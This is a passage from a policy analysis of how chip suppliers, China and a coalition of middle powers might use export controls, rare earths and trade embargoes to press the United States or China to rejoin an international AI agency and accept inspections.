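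It is less clear how long this leverage will last. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that each use of it pushes other countries to build their own mines and refineries, as Japan did after a dispute with China in 2010. He thinks chip controls last longer because the best chips keep improving, so anyone cut off falls further behind. He also thinks a Chinese ban would raise prices inside China, citing a 40% rise in one benchmark in August 2025. This argument seems weak, because that rise followed a disruption to shipments, whereas an export ban should leave more material in China.

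Camba is probably right about the long run. But the new mines and refineries he lists would not seriously weaken China's position until the early 2030s, and an AI agency might need to influence a departing state within months.

China's success was also limited. Washington reversed or suspended measures that were only months old but kept its main controls on the most advanced chips. Getting the United States to rejoin an agency and open its AI laboratories to inspectors would be a far bigger demand. The Netherlands seems unlikely to achieve that when China, which has the strongest chokepoint, could not even get the best chips.

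### Pressing China

If China left, the suppliers and the United States would be on the same side. They already keep EUV machines and the best AI chips from China, and since late 2024 US rules have also restricted sales of HBM. An agency could ask the Dutch government to maintain its existing restrictions on ASML and close some gaps, rather than take a new and frightening step.

China has much more trouble with these controls than its skill in designing models would suggest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Even that output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

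Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The weakness of its individual chips would then also limit its output, because Chinese factories cannot make circuits as small as TSMC's.

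If the 100 units in the earlier example represent 20 million H100-equivalents, China starts with 10 units, and Huawei's 2026 output adds about 4.4. If Chinese companies got no other chips while world compute grew to 330 units, China's share would fall from 10% to a little over 4%. Other Chinese chipmakers would raise that share, but not enough to prevent a large drop.

The rest of China's economy is vulnerable too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch AI traced chips of all kinds through the industries that use them, so its estimate is a better guide to economic damage than to lost AI training. But economic damage might persuade a government to resume negotiations.

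This plan is weak because China already faces most of the restrictions it would impose. The suppliers could still stop selling DUV machines or repairing the ones in Chinese factories. The United States could withdraw its late-2025 agreement to let some Chinese customers buy older Nvidia chips, and cloud companies could stop renting chips to Chinese developers. These threats are real, but they would be much stronger if China had gained better access to chips by joining the agency, because it would then have more to lose by leaving.

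Long embargoes also let some technology through and encourage the target to develop substitutes. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The growth of its controls weakened enforcement and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. ICLE, an American legal and economic research centre, says that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines by July 2022, though the controls have kept it from making them in large numbers. ORF Middle East cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese factories will have such machines in useful numbers before 2030.

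China could retaliate against the suppliers by restricting rare earth exports. Its October 2025 rules specifically covered exports for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so it could hurt TSMC, Samsung and ASML at the same time. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that Beijing could use its control of critical materials to disrupt AI plans in the United States and allied countries. The suppliers would need stockpiles before they tightened an embargo, though they would have the American government's help.

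None of this would let an inspector into a Chinese laboratory. With the 14.4 units in the example, or nearly 2.9 million H100-equivalents, Chinese developers could still carry out about 100 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The suppliers could keep China from catching up in compute and make membership more attractive, but they could not replace the agency's knowledge of what Chinese developers were doing.

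### Pressing the United States

The suppliers' physical hold on the United States is very strong. Rhodium Group emphasises that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on equipment and materials that sometimes come from a single company. If TSMC stopped supplying chips, an American president could not create a replacement by order, and the large AI companies' building plans would collapse.

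But the suppliers would suffer just as badly, because the four American designers that buy nearly all the HBM would be hard to replace as customers. Epoch AI points out that demand for these parts has made TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix the three most valuable non-state-owned companies in Asia. Their governments would be putting these companies at risk in order to discipline foreign ones.

Huawei is the one other customer that could use the factories. It designs AI chips and is short of what Taiwan and South Korea supply. If China stayed in the agency and the suppliers ignored American controls, TSMC could make Huawei's chips again. That might keep world production well above a quarter of the plan. But the option is less attractive than it first appears, because Taiwan would be helping to arm the government that threatens to invade it.

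The United States could also retaliate by shutting down much of the chip industry. The chip policy analyst Gregory Allen, quoted by ICLE, wrote that the December 2024 US rules could capture "all of the [chipmaking equipment] made by any company on Earth". Foreign factories would keep the machines they had, but they could lose spare parts, repairs and software updates from American companies. Washington could then apply pressure through tariffs, finance or defence. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on American military support, and the first two also belong to Pax Silica.

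A joint embargo would pass Dylan's first test and might pass the second, because the United States would lose memory, processors and packaging at once. It would probably fail the third. Each supplier would also be tempted to make a separate deal. If South Korea gave in first, it would keep its memory sales and its security guarantee, leaving Taiwan alone in a dispute with Washington.

The suppliers would do better to ask for less, such as requiring buyers to say where new chips would go or building in a feature that confirms a chip's location. CNAS (2026) already recommends location verification to help the United States catch smugglers, so American officials might find it hard to object to the technology itself. After a US exit, the agency could then estimate how fast American compute was expanding and where the largest clusters were, though it still would not know what each chip was doing.

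### A coalition of middle powers

One proposal would use a much larger coalition to attempt what individual suppliers cannot do. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. The proposal does not assume that the United States or China would join at first. Members would accept inspections and limits like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, then use trade to press everyone else to accept them too.

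The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country went ahead with dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise in steps that members had agreed beforehand:

- tighter export controls
- sanctions on particular targets
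- broad trade embargoes
- complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

With fixed steps, a government outside the agreement would know the penalty for each breach, and members would all impose it at the same time, so Washington or Beijing could not easily single out the first country to act. Waiting for 20% also means that early members would not have to confront a superpower while there were only a few of them.

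The European Union and India could meet the 20% threshold and start the agreement by themselves, since together they have about 21% of world output and 23% of the world's people. Their coalition would include ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, but not TSMC, the Korean memory makers or the Japanese chemical companies. It could therefore slow the construction of new chip factories but not stop the supply of chips.

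The Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have the most leverage, but they could not bring the agreement into force on their own because together they have about 11% of world output and less than 4% of the population. A threshold based on chip supply would fit the purpose better. For example, it could require that members include the home countries of TSMC and at least two of the three memory makers. This would make it harder for the agreement to take effect, but less likely that it would do so without the means to succeed.

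A coalition with 20% of world output would also be poorly placed to isolate the United States, which has about a quarter. Members would lose access to an economy larger than all of theirs combined. The balance would improve as more countries joined, since all countries other than the United States together have about three-quarters of world output. But the coalition would first have to survive the period when it was weakest and American pressure on individual members would work best.

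The proposal's supporters accept that its first version did not deal with this problem. They suggest very heavy penalties for members who defect, along with a shared conviction that superintelligence is a mortal danger. Such conviction could help, because a government that expected to lose its independence or its population would tolerate tariffs it would otherwise find unbearable. But heavy penalties would also scare off governments that were not yet convinced. The shipping vote, in which American threats helped to change several governments' positions, is a discouraging precedent.

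The proposal's most ambitious claim is that the coalition could eventually turn the superpowers against each other. Each could seriously damage its rival by joining, so each might want to join first. This is more believable for China, which would have more reason to fear being left out because of the chip supply chain. If the United States joined, it and the suppliers could hold China to a few per cent of the world's compute. If China joined, it would bring rare earths and a huge market, but the United States would still have its installed chips, its designs and some factories of its own. The coalition would therefore still need to win over the United States.

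A chip embargo may also be too slow. It would take a year or more to change the balance of compute, while an American training run using installed chips could finish in a few months. The supporters warn that a government which believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. The agreement would then have little to rely on except its claim to self-defence. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but it is very hard to imagine any of them attacking a data centre in Tennessee.
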